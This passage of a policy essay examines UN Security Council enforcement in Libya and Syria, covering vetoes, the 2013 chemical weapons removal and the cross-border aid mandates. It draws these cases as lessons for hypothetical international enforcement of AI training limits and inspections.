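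States acting under paragraph 4 had to report their measures to the Council immediately, and those enforcing the no-fly zone had to supply a concept of operations. The Secretary-General was to report within seven days and then every month, and a panel of up to eight experts would monitor the sanctions. These requirements kept the Council informed but gave it no means to object. The Council had promised to keep its measures under review based on Libya's compliance, but it set no similar test for NATO's compliance.

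The authorisation also had no expiry date. Ending it required a new Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. International lawyers call this the reverse veto. Russia or China could have vetoed the authorisation on 17 March, but they could not revoke it once it had passed.

A Council order on AI could expand in the same way. Suppose it told a state to stop all training above a compute threshold and authorised members to take "all necessary measures" to enforce this. The few countries able to do so would probably be home to competing AI companies. The order could be much more exact than "protect civilians", since a threshold is a number. But a state that stopped a training run could restart it for as long as it had the chips. Someone would point this out, as happened with Gaddafi's army, and propose removing the chips. If the government then hid some of them,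 someone would propose removing the government.

Russia and China abstained on Libya without answers to Churkin's questions, and they are unlikely to do that again. In return for not vetoing an order to impose AI safety measures, they would probably want it to list the permitted means of enforcement and set an end date. The enforcing states would dislike both conditions. Their objection to the end date would be reasonable, because a single veto on renewal could end enforcement before the danger had passed.

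## Syria, 2011–2018: vetoes, and the removal of chemical weapons

Syria's uprising began in March 2011, the same month the Council authorised force in Libya. President Bashar al-Assad's troops fired on demonstrators, deserters and civilians took up arms, and the civil war lasted until rebels drove Assad out in December 2024. Singh and Dukhan's *From Libya to Syria* cites a count of more than 230,000 documented civilian deaths by March 2023. Assad's own forces did much of the killing, so few governments have failed more manifestly to protect their people.

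The Security Council never authorised force against Assad's government or imposed sanctions on it. In September 2013, however, the Council voted unanimously to require the government to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under international inspection. Russia helped to design this plan, although it blocked almost every other attempt to put pressure on Assad.

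### Thirteen vetoes

Russia vetoed eighteen Security Council drafts on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023, according to *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), on the reference site SCProcedure. The UN's own list has the same eighteen dates. Five of the drafts dealt with border crossings for aid, and the other thirteen dealt with other matters.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
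|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2011 | Condemned the crackdown and raised the possibility of sanctions | 9–2–4 | China, Russia |
| 4 February 2012 | Backed the Arab League's plan for a political transition | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 19 July 2012 | Threatened sanctions if the government ignored a peace plan | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |
| 22 May 2014 | Referred Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
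| 8 October 2016 | Demanded an end to air strikes on Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 5 December 2016 | Demanded a seven-day truce in Aleppo | 11–3–1 | China, Russia |
| 28 February 2017 | Imposed sanctions over chemical attacks | 9–3–3 | China, Russia |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemned a sarin attack and demanded cooperation with investigators | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 October 2017 | Renewed the chemical weapons investigators' mandate for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
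| 16 November 2017 | Renewed the same mandate for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Extended the same mandate by thirty days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 April 2018 | Created a new body of investigators | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 19 September 2019 | Demanded a ceasefire in Idlib | 12–2–1 | China, Russia |

China joined Russia in seven of these vetoes and abstained on the other six drafts. It never vetoed a Syrian draft on its own.

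The sponsors of the first draft resolution made several concessions, which Mark Lyall Grant, the British ambassador, listed after the vote, according to the meeting record (UN, 2011). They had removed the sanctions, called on all sides to reject violence, as Russia wanted, and cited Article 41 so that any later steps would have to be non-military. The final text contained a condemnation, some demands, and an intention to review Syria's conduct after thirty days. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called it a "vastly watered down text". Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, more or less admitted that the concessions had been irrelevant, saying the result was "not a question of the acceptability of wording" but a conflict of political approaches.

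Four months later Morocco put forward another draft resolution on behalf of the Arab League. By then Lyall Grant put the death toll at about 6,000. Little in the draft was left to object to. According to the UN (2012) record, it contained no sanctions, no arms embargo and no international investigation, which Germany would have liked. *The Responsibility to Protect and the Arab Spring* (Garwood-Gowers, 2013) notes that the draft also stated that it authorised no military action under Article 42. Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it as unbalanced.

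In July 2012 the sponsors brought back the threat of sanctions, to enforce a peace plan that Kofi Annan had negotiated as envoy of the UN and the Arab League. In May 2014 France went much further and proposed a referral to the International Criminal Court, covering crimes by both the government and its armed opponents. Like Libya, Syria had not joined the court, so the prosecutor needed a referral from the Council.

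From 2016, the draft resolutions became more limited again. Russia vetoed one that called for a week's truce in a single city, and it vetoed Japan's draft of November 2017, which would only have extended an existing investigation by thirty days.

The Council could agree on measures that Damascus had accepted. In April 2012 it voted unanimously to send unarmed observers, with the Syrian government's consent, to monitor Annan's plan. The observers suspended their patrols in June because the fighting had become too dangerous.

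### Was it Libya?

One explanation for the vetoes is that Russia and China had allowed the Libyan resolution to pass, saw NATO use it to help remove Gaddafi, and were determined not to let that happen again. The other is that Russia was protecting a friendly government and would have vetoed the Syrian resolutions regardless of Libya. A carefully drafted mandate might have prevented the vetoes if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

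Churkin's speech of October 2011 is the best evidence that the Libyan intervention explains the vetoes on Syria. He told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience, in which a demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade. South Africa, which had voted for force in Libya, now abstained, and its ambassador complained that states had gone far beyond the Council's mandates. Zhu Wenqi, a Chinese law professor and former diplomat, wrote that the Council failed to act on Syria because of "reflections by China and Russia" on what had followed the Libyan resolutions (quoted in Amann, 2013, *China's stance on Syria informed by use of responsibility to protect doctrine*).

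In *Libyan Case a Red Herring in Syria Dilemma* (The Global Observatory, 2014), Alex Bellamy, a professor of international security in Australia, reviewed the statements and votes and found surprisingly little to link the Syria vetoes to Libya. China had never mentioned Libya in its formal comments to the Council on Syria. Russia mentioned it at the first veto, left it out at the second, and raised it again more forcefully at the third. I would not put much weight on this, because diplomats choose the arguments they expect to work best, and leaving Libya out of one speech hardly proves that Russia had stopped thinking about it.

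Bellamy's evidence from other countries' votes is better. India had been nearly as critical of NATO as Russia was and abstained in October 2011, but it voted for both 2012 drafts. South Africa voted for the Arab League draft too. (Bellamy also counts Brazil among the critics who changed their minds, but Brazil abstained on the only Syrian draft it voted on in those years.) If anger over Libya had been enough to defeat a resolution on Syria, it should have changed these governments' votes as well.

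Earlier vetoes are also evidence against Libya as the main cause of the Syria vetoes. Russia and China both vetoed draft resolutions on Myanmar in January 2007 and Zimbabwe in July 2008, before NATO bombed Libya. *Reading the Veto on Syria*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes the governments of Myanmar and Zimbabwe as traditional allies of Russia and China.

The timing gives some support to the Libyan explanation. On 3 August 2011 Russia and China accepted a Council statement condemning the Syrian crackdown. Tripoli fell later that month, and in October Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that France described as close to the August statement. Singh and Dukhan argue that the two countries were more open to pressure on Assad before Gaddafi fell than after. But the October draft raised the possibility of sanctions, while a Council statement has no legal force,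 so the texts were somewhat less similar than France suggested. Singh and Dukhan also concede in a footnote that there is little evidence that Russia and China would have treated Syria differently without the Libyan intervention.

Russia had real but modest interests to protect in Syria. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Syria hosted Russia's only naval base outside the former Soviet Union, at Tartus, and quoted a Moscow academic who thought relations with Assad were much closer than they had been with Gaddafi. Rice said that at least one of the vetoing states was still delivering weapons to Assad. But the Carnegie Endowment (2012) called Tartus a resupply facility, and noted that Russia had to lend Syria money to buy Russian arms and had forgiven a multibillion-dollar Soviet debt. Arms sales to a customer that could not pay seem a weak reason to risk a diplomatic fight.

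Allison (2013), in *Russia and Syria*, argues that Libya alone does not explain Russian policy and that commentators overstate Russia's material interests. In this account, Moscow's bigger worry was domestic. It saw the calls for Assad to go as another case of Western governments deciding which rulers were legitimate, and feared that the same standard might one day be applied to Russia or its authoritarian neighbours. This explanation fits the February 2012 veto best. The draft resolution authorised neither force nor sanctions, so NATO could not have stretched it into a mandate for war, but it did endorse a plan under which Assad would hand over power.

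Garwood-Gowers considers the Libyan backlash a central factor but thinks the Council would probably have struggled to agree on Syria anyway. That seems about right to me, though I put more weight on the second point. Libya gave Russia a respectable argument and probably lost the sponsors a few votes in October 2011, but they still had the nine they needed. China's position is harder to judge. Mark Katz, writing for Al-Monitor in 2012, doubted that Beijing would have voted against the February draft if Moscow had abstained, and China's six later abstentions suggest that it cared less than Russia did.

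Russia joined the war in September 2015, and its own aircraft were bombing Assad's opponents, so the argument about Libya hardly matters from then on. Nine of the thirteen vetoes came after that. The October 2016 draft resolution on Aleppo would have stopped Russian flights as well as Syrian ones.

Similarly, a permanent member might veto a draft resolution on an ally's AI project even after the sponsors had removed the sanctions, the inspections and every mention of force, because it objected to the Security Council finding fault at all.

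### Resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400. UN inspectors who were already in the capital confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it. The United States, Britain and France blamed Assad, and Russia blamed the rebels.

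President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and he now prepared air strikes. But the British Parliament voted against taking part on 29 August, and Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it might well have refused. On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the American secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, took up the idea within hours, and Syria agreed.

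Kerry and Lavrov settled the terms in Geneva on 14 September. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, the same day. On 27 September the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), approved a schedule for destroying the stock, and the Security Council endorsed it that night in Resolution 2118. The Council found that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened international peace, forbade Syria to use, make, keep or transfer them, and ordered it to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access. If Syria disobeyed, the Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII". The United States and France had wanted those measures authorised in advance, but Russia insisted that any penalty require another vote.

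Assad took the threat of force seriously, and Moscow probably did too, because American strikes could have tipped the war against him and Russia could not have prevented them. The agreement removed that danger in exchange for weapons he could no longer use openly, and he kept the artillery and aircraft that were doing most of the killing. It also made him a necessary partner, because only his government could bring the chemicals to port.

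Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with the legal difficulty, since inspectors now had its agreement to enter. Syria consented with American warships off its coast, so it was only partly an unwilling state. Governments could send inspectors within days because the treaty and its inspectorate had existed since 1997. A state that agreed under similar pressure to limit its AI training would have no such inspectorate to admit.

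### What the inspectors removed and what they missed

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, of which roughly 1,000 tonnes were mustard agent or the main ingredients of nerve agents. Inspectors arrived on 1 October 2013, in the middle of a war, and by the end of the month Syria had disabled its declared equipment for making and mixing the agents. Removing the chemicals took longer. The first cargo left the port of Latakia in January 2014, and the last left on 23 June, after Syria had missed a February deadline for shipping everything out and a revised one in late April. Denmark and Norway supplied the cargo ships, and Russian and Chinese warships helped to escort them. Technicians aboard the *Cape Ray*, an American ship in the Mediterranean, neutralised about 600 tonnes by August, although the schedule had required the whole stock to be destroyed by 30 June. Plants in several countries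 destroyed most of the rest, and the work ended in January 2016.

The removal of chemical weapons achieved far more than any other measure the Council took against Assad, but it was limited because the inspectors were checking a list that his government had written. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all the declared chemicals removed from Syria and all 27 declared production facilities. However, the inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared or unaccounted-for agents and munitions.

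Inspectors made progress only after Assad fell. The new authorities gave them visas, escorts and full access to sites and staff, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now believes that more than a hundred others may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than twenty locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. They had found traces of warfare agents in buried barrels, but did not yet know what had happened to 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

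That month, a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in the northern coastal region and central Syria. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that they included the type used at Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed his staff's view since 2014 that the old government had withheld information and "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" them (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November, Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

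The inspectors knew that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was wrong, but for twelve years they could not find the undeclared bombs. An AI inspectorate that began with a state's own list of its data centres could have the same problem, although a large data centre would be harder to hide than a store of bombs because it uses so much electricity.

Another gap in the agreement was chlorine. Factories and waterworks use it, so the treaty bans it as a weapon but lets states keep it for ordinary purposes. In April 2014, while the declared stock was still leaving the country, Syrian helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on villages. Advanced chips raise a similar difficulty, because chips that train a forbidden model can also do legitimate work.

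### The investigators who named names

By 2015 OPCW teams had confirmed several chlorine attacks, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August of that year the Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body with staff from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

Over two years the investigators assigned responsibility for six attacks. They blamed Islamic State for two mustard agent attacks, at Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. They blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks, at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. The sixth was the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town. Singh and Dukhan put the death toll there at more than sixty.

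The chlorine findings came out in 2016. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on Syrian commanders, officials and companies, and a ban on selling helicopters to Syria. Russia and China vetoed the draft. In Resolution 2118, three and a half years earlier, the Council had decided to impose Chapter VII measures for such violations, but Russia had insisted that this require a second vote, which allowed it to veto the sanctions.

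Russia nevertheless voted to renew the investigators' mandate in October and November 2016, after the first findings against Assad, so it did not object to every assignment of blame. Khan Shaykhun was more serious because sarin was one of the weapons that Syria was supposed to have surrendered. A finding against the government would mean that the agreement Lavrov had negotiated had left Assad able to use sarin.

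On 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators were due to report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of their mandate. Its diplomats said that the Council should read the report first. The investigators then concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. They based this partly on impurities in the sarin, which matched those in samples of an ingredient that Syria had handed over in 2014 during the cooperative inspections.

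Russia criticized the investigators' methods. Nobody had visited the crater, because the area was too dangerous, and the team that went to the air base from which the aircraft had allegedly flown took no samples there. These were fair criticisms and would have been good reasons to demand more fieldwork. Russia proposed its own draft, which would have extended the mandate if the investigators changed their methods and set their conclusion aside, but it attracted little support. On 16 and 17 November, Russia vetoed two more renewals, including Japan's thirty-day extension, and the Mechanism closed.

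Russia had good reason to treat the two inspections differently. It helped design the 2013 inspection, and each shipment of chemicals that left Latakia made Syria look cooperative and Russia look useful. Russia did not control the investigation into who had used the weapons, and after the Khan Shaykhun attack it could expect only more trouble from that investigation.

They also had different legal footings. The Mechanism's mandate had to be renewed every year, so Russia could end it with a single veto. Resolution 2118 has no expiry date, which protected the inspectors from a Russian veto, just as an open-ended authorisation had protected NATO's campaign in Libya. The OPCW still cites the resolution as part of the legal basis for its work in Syria under Assad's successors.

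After the last of these failures, in April 2018, governments turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. That June its members voted by 82 to 24 to set up the organisation's own team to identify perpetrators. The team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons, but Syria did nothing the council asked. The following April the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, which was about the strongest penalty they could impose by themselves.

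### Strikes without the Council

On 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles from its ships at Shayrat, the air base from which it believed the attack had come, without waiting for the investigators. On 7 April 2018, helicopters dropped chlorine on Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus. Russia vetoed a new investigative body on 10 April, and on 14 April American, British and French forces fired about a hundred missiles at three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme.

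The Council had authorised neither operation, and none of the three governments was defending itself against an attack. The British government justified the second strike as humanitarian intervention, the doctrine that R2P was supposed to replace. Russia asked the Council to condemn the strike and got three votes, with eight against and four abstentions. Most members would not approve the strikes in advance or denounce them afterwards, much as governments had reacted to Kosovo.

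The first strike did not deter Assad for long. Syrian aircraft were using Shayrat again within days, and the chlorine attack on Douma came a year later. No chemical attack on that scale followed the second strike, although by then Assad was winning the war around Damascus and had less need of such attacks. American commanders warned the Russians before hitting Shayrat, and in 2018 the allies chose targets where they did not expect to kill any Russians.

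## Aid to Syria without the government's consent, 2014–2026

On 14 July 2014, Russia and China voted to let UN aid into Syria without its government's permission, less than two months after vetoing a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court. The Security Council had never before imposed relief operations on a state at war. It continued these operations for nine years, although the Syrian government never accepted them and had the support of a permanent member.

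Aid could reach rebel-held Syria in two ways. Cross-border aid came straight from a neighbouring country, usually Türkiye. Cross-line aid started in government-held territory and crossed the front line, so Assad's officials could decide what went, where and when. Russia and China wanted cross-line aid to replace cross-border aid.

### The dispute over consent

Under international humanitarian law, the body of rules on armed conflict, outsiders need a state's consent to run relief operations on its territory, but the state may not withhold that consent arbitrarily. The consequences of an arbitrary refusal are largely undefined. The Syrian government often refused consent, expecting hardship to undermine support for the rebels, as the Diakonia International Humanitarian Law Centre explains in *The United Nations Security Council and Humanitarian Operations in Syria* (2022).

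In March 2013 Patricia O'Brien, then the UN's chief lawyer, advised that UN agencies could continue operations the government had already accepted, even in areas it had lost, but needed its approval for new ones. The agencies followed this so strictly that they would not fund or coordinate other groups that crossed the border without permission.

The Council began by demanding access. In February 2014 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2139, which required all parties to let UN agencies and their partners cross front lines and borders. Syria then had a duty to consent, but no one else had a right to enter if it refused. Global Observatory's *Opening the Door to Humanitarian Aid in Syria* (2014) uses Darfur to illustrate this difference, where the Council demanded in 2007 that all parties cooperate with aid organisations, but Sudan still expelled some of them in 2009.

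That April, thirty-five lawyers told the UN in an open letter, which ReliefWeb carried as *There is no legal barrier to UN cross-border operations in Syria*, that it could deliver aid across the border without the government's consent. They argued that the rebels' consent was enough in areas the rebels controlled. They also argued that when a government refused for an arbitrary reason, such as starving civilians on the enemy's side, relief became lawful without its consent. The UN rejected the advice the next day and said it would need a stronger Council resolution, according to Reuters' *UN says needs Syrian government consent for cross-border aid deliveries* (2014).

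Naz Modirzadeh, a legal scholar at Harvard, thought the UN was right. The Geneva Conventions let an impartial body such as the Red Cross "offer its services" to any party in a civil war, and the letter relied on rebels being able to accept. Modirzadeh knew of no state that read the rule this way (*Strong Words, Weak Arguments*, 2014). Even if a rebel group could accept aid workers who were already in the country, that did not mean it could let them in across an international border, and the groups in question included Islamic State. A state that arbitrarily refuses aid breaks the law and is responsible for the breach, but this does not entitle UN agencies to override the refusal. The Council had made the demand, so it had to decide what to do when Syria ignored it.

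This seems right as a reading of the law in 2014, and the Diakonia report reached a similar conclusion about the UN and foreign governments. But the rules on sovereignty do not bind private aid organisations. If they crossed without permission, they broke only Syrian law, and foreign governments could lawfully pay for their work.

A better argument for sending aid across the border without Assad's consent appeared later. In *Does International Law Close Open Borders for Humanitarian Aid?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023), Ansgar Münichsdorfer pointed out that Türkiye had occupied parts of northern Syria since 2016. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power must accept relief for people who lack supplies, and its consent is sufficient. The argument did not cover the busiest crossing, Bab al-Hawa, because the Islamist group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) controlled the Syrian side. It would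 also have required the UN to call Türkiye an occupier while depending on Türkiye for nearly every truck. Amnesty International (2023) went further and argued that aid on which civilians depended for survival was legal, whatever the Council decided.

The UN never accepted any of these arguments, which is much of why the Council's votes mattered. If UN agencies had believed they could cross the border without the Council's authorization, a Russian veto would have embarrassed them without stopping them.

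The Diakonia report calls the UN "timorous at every juncture". But UN agencies had staff in Damascus, and the government could expel them, refuse visas or hold up convoys. In 2019, more than half of the people the UN and its partners reached each month lived outside the north-west and north-east, mostly under government rule. Those people could have lost their aid if the UN had defied Assad at the border.

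### What Resolution 2165 authorised

Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg, all elected members of the Council, sponsored the resolution. During the talks, which took more than a month, Syria warned that deliveries without its consent would amount to an attack, and circulated a letter from Arab and Syrian lawyers opposing any use of Chapter VII, as *Syria says UN aid delivery without consent amounts to attack* (2014) reports.

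In paragraph 2 of *Resolution 2165* (2014), the UN Security Council authorised UN humanitarian agencies and their partners to use routes across the front lines and four named border crossings, "in addition to those already in use": Bab al-Hawa and Bab al-Salam from Türkiye, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq, and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. The UN only had to notify the Syrian authorities. Paragraph 3 set up a team of UN monitors to check that the trucks carried only relief supplies. Under paragraph 5, both arrangements would end after 180 days unless the Council renewed them.

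The resolution called the humanitarian situation "a threat to peace and security in the region" and cited members' duty under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. This was enough to bind Syria, even though the resolution did not mention Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had advised in 1971 that the Council can make binding decisions without invoking that chapter.

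The omission helped reassure Moscow that the text could not be used to justify force, as Resolution 1973 had been in Libya. Russia and China also wanted a weaker threat of punishment. In the final text the Council "affirms" that it will take further measures against anyone who disobeys, whereas an earlier draft had "decides", so penalties would need a second vote. The first draft had also demanded blanket cross-border access, according to the Moscow Times' *Russia Backs UN Security Council Resolution on Syrian Aid* (2014). After the vote Churkin stressed that the text contained no automatic mechanism for using force, according to the United Nations' *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014).

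### How the convoys worked

The UN Secretary-General's *Review of United Nations humanitarian cross-line and cross-border operations* (2020) describes the procedure for cross-border convoys. Two days before a convoy left, the UN told Damascus which crossing it would use, what it would carry, how many trucks it would have and which district it would supply. A team of 22 monitors, with a budget of $2.3 million a year, watched workers load the goods and made random checks. At the border, workers moved everything from Turkish trucks to Syrian ones. Contractors then checked the supplies at warehouses and distribution points inside Syria. In almost 2,000 assessments in 2019, they found no evidence of systematic diversion.

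Hardly any UN staff went with the goods. The resolution did not exclude them, but the fighting and the risk of kidnapping were serious, and Jordan and Türkiye restricted who could cross. Agencies with offices in Damascus also feared that the government would punish them there. Local organisations did most of the work, and the UN supervised remotely.

The authorisation for cross-line aid was in the same sentence as the one for cross-border aid and had the same legal force, but the UN never used it without the government's specific permission. According to Diakonia, soldiers would at best have turned the convoys back, and nobody was willing to risk a worse response. No cross-line convoy had reached the north-west by May 2020. The armed groups in Idlib, the province beyond Bab al-Hawa, also had to agree to any convoy.

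An order to inspect an AI data centre resembles the cross-line clause, because the unwilling state would control the road, the gate and the engineers. Restrictions on advanced chips resemble the cross-border clause, because other governments control the factories and ports that the chips come from. Council approval would probably achieve much more for chip restrictions than for inspections.

### From four crossings to one

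The Council renewed the arrangement ten times.

| Date and resolution | Named crossings | Duration | For–against–abstaining | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 (2165) | 4 | 180 days | 15–0–0 | – |
| December 2014 (2191) | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 | – |
| December 2015 (2258) | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 | – |
| December 2016 (2332) | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 | – |
| December 2017 (2393) | 4 | 12 months | 12–0–3 | Bolivia, China, Russia |
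| December 2018 (2449) | 4 | 12 months | 13–0–2 | China, Russia |
| January 2020 (2504) | 2 | 6 months | 11–0–4 | China, Russia, UK, US |
| July 2020 (2533) | 1 | 12 months | 12–0–3 | China, Dominican Republic, Russia |
| July 2021 (2585) | 1 | 6 months, then 6 more | 15–0–0 | – |
| July 2022 (2642) | 1 | 6 months | 12–0–3 | France, UK, US |
| January 2023 (2672) | 1 | 6 months | 15–0–0 | – |

Al-Ramtha was the first crossing to fall out of use. Assad's forces recaptured the Syrian side of the border there in the summer of 2018, and UN deliveries through the crossing stopped, even though the Council's authorisation remained valid for another eighteen months.

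In December 2019 Russia and China vetoed a renewal for the first time, and a rival Russian draft fell short of nine votes. On 10 January 2020, the day the mandate ran out, the Council dropped Al-Ramtha and Al Yarubiyah and renewed the two Turkish crossings for only six months. Britain and the United States abstained. The American delegation called the text "wholly inadequate to the needs of the Syrian people", but if either country had vetoed it, the UN would have lost its authorization to use the two remaining crossings as well.

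The loss of the Al Yarubiyah crossing cut off medical supplies that the UN could not get to the north-east any other way. Only 109 UN trucks had ever used the crossing, which Islamic State's presence had kept shut until 2018. Sending the supplies from Damascus required approval from the foreign ministry, then from the health ministry for each agency in each convoy, and then from the security services at the warehouse. In the first months of 2020 the World Health Organization did not obtain all the approvals for any road convoy. The UN Secretary-General reported that deliveries from Damascus had reached only 31 per cent of the health facilities that had depended on the crossing, including 6 of 12 hospitals and 3 of 37 mobile medical units. Some clinics were about to run out of insulin and anaesthetics, and the pandemic had just reached the region.

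Private aid organisations continued to enter from Iraq at another crossing, Fishkhabour, with money from individual governments. The UN stopped funding and coordinating its partners there. Diakonia argues that this caution was unnecessary, because each renewal removed only the crossings it named and left in place the authorisation for those "already in use" in 2014, which included Fishkhabour. The Secretary-General nevertheless held that the UN would need the Council's authorisation for any replacement.

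### Five votes in July 2020

Because the renewal lasted only six months, the Council took up the question again in the summer. Belgium and Germany, which drafted the Council's texts on Syrian aid, first proposed keeping both Turkish crossings for a year and, because of the pandemic, reopening Al Yarubiyah for six months. Russia wanted to keep only Bab al-Hawa, for six months. Before the first vote, Belgium and Germany dropped Al Yarubiyah from their proposal.

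| Date | Sponsor | Crossings and duration | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Belgium, Germany | Two, 12 months | 13–2–0 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
| 8 July | Russia | One, 6 months | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
| 10 July | Belgium, Germany | Two, 6 months | 13–2–0 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
| 10 July | Russia | One, 12 months | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
| 11 July | Belgium, Germany | One, 12 months | 12–0–3 | Adopted |

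On the Friday evening, with the mandate about to expire, the sponsors proposed a last compromise that would have kept Bab al-Salam open for three months, but Russia refused. On Saturday afternoon the Council adopted what was essentially Russia's second offer without its passages on sanctions. Of the seven members that had voted against that offer the night before, six voted for the new text. Russia abstained, as did the seventh, the Dominican Republic, in protest at the loss of the crossings.

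Russia and China also wanted the Secretary-General to report on the harm done by American and European sanctions on Syria, but the Council rejected their amendments. According to Security Council Report's *Six Days, Five Resolutions, One Border Crossing* (2020), a Russian amendment on cross-line aid and the Chinese amendments each won eight votes, one short of adoption. Other members clearly had some sympathy with Moscow's complaints even when they rejected its drafts.

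Losing Bab al-Salam mattered because a front line separated the two areas that the Turkish crossings served. In a statement attached to Heusgen (2020), *Letter dated 9 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council*, Belgium's ambassador said that aid through Bab al-Salam reached the region north of Aleppo, then home to more than 800,000 displaced people. The UN now had to supply both areas through Bab al-Hawa. Bab al-Salam stayed open to commercial lorries and other organisations' aid, as Münichsdorfer notes, but the UN's convoys stopped using it for legal reasons.

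The next renewal, in July 2021, came out of private talks between Russia and the United States. Both could accept the text because it was ambiguous about how long the renewal would last. Western governments read it as one year, while Russia read it as six months, with six more if a report from the Secretary-General satisfied it. In January 2022 Russia announced in a television interview that it was satisfied, and the mandate continued without a vote.

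In July 2022, five months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal of the authorization. It accepted six months and insisted that any further extension require a new resolution. The authorization was due to expire in January 2023, in the middle of winter. The Council voted unanimously that month to extend it for another six months.

### July 2023

On 6 February 2023 an earthquake struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria and put the Bab al-Hawa crossing out of use for a few days. A week after the earthquake, Assad gave the UN permission to use two other crossings from Türkiye, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, for three months, and in May he extended it for three more. He controlled neither crossing, so his permission changed only the UN's view of what it could lawfully do, but it showed that the UN could run convoys from Türkiye on his terms.

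Brazil and Switzerland, now responsible for the Syrian aid texts, proposed a twelve-month renewal of Bab al-Hawa on 29 June. Britain and the United States wanted the other two crossings included. Russia offered six months, and China wanted more in the text on cross-line aid and early recovery (repairs to basic services). By the last day, 10 July, all ten elected members had settled on nine months as a compromise. The United Arab Emirates then passed on a proposal from Russia and Syria for six months, with three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. The sponsors thought most of the Council would reject it, since the purpose of the arrangement was to avoid needing that consent.

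The mandate expired that night, and the Council voted on two drafts the next morning, as recorded in its *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2023). Thirteen members voted for the nine-month draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's six-month draft. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

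Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that the disagreement was about the content of the text, not the timetable. He complained that aid without Syria's consent violated its sovereignty, that it supplied terrorists in Idlib, and that Western donors paid for early recovery only outside government areas while sanctions strangled the rest of the country. He also ruled out a short extension to allow more talks. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that reviewing the mandate every six months, a term Western governments had reluctantly accepted in 2022, had been the regular arrangement since the previous July.

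Up to this point the week had followed the pattern of earlier years. Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism* observes that Russian vetoes had become part of the negotiations and were usually followed by new drafts and an agreement. In 2023 Russia stopped negotiating after the veto. It could do so because there was already a way to continue the aid without the Council, in use at two crossings.

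On 13 July Syria offered the UN the use of Bab al-Hawa for six months, "in full cooperation and coordination with the Syrian Government". Russia's deputy ambassador declared the old mechanism "officially dead" the same day. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, told Syria that its permission could be a lawful basis for the convoys but that two of the conditions were unacceptable, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023). One barred the UN from communicating with groups Syria regarded as terrorist, but those groups ran the area the trucks were driving into. The other required the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent to supervise distribution, although neither was present there.

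While they argued, UN trucks could use only the two smaller crossings. In early August the UN announced an understanding with Damascus that opened Bab al-Hawa for six months. The UN said the terms let it deal with every party on the ground and keep its operational independence, so Syria had given way on the conditions, at least in practice. The first UN convoy since the lapse went through Bab al-Hawa on 19 September.

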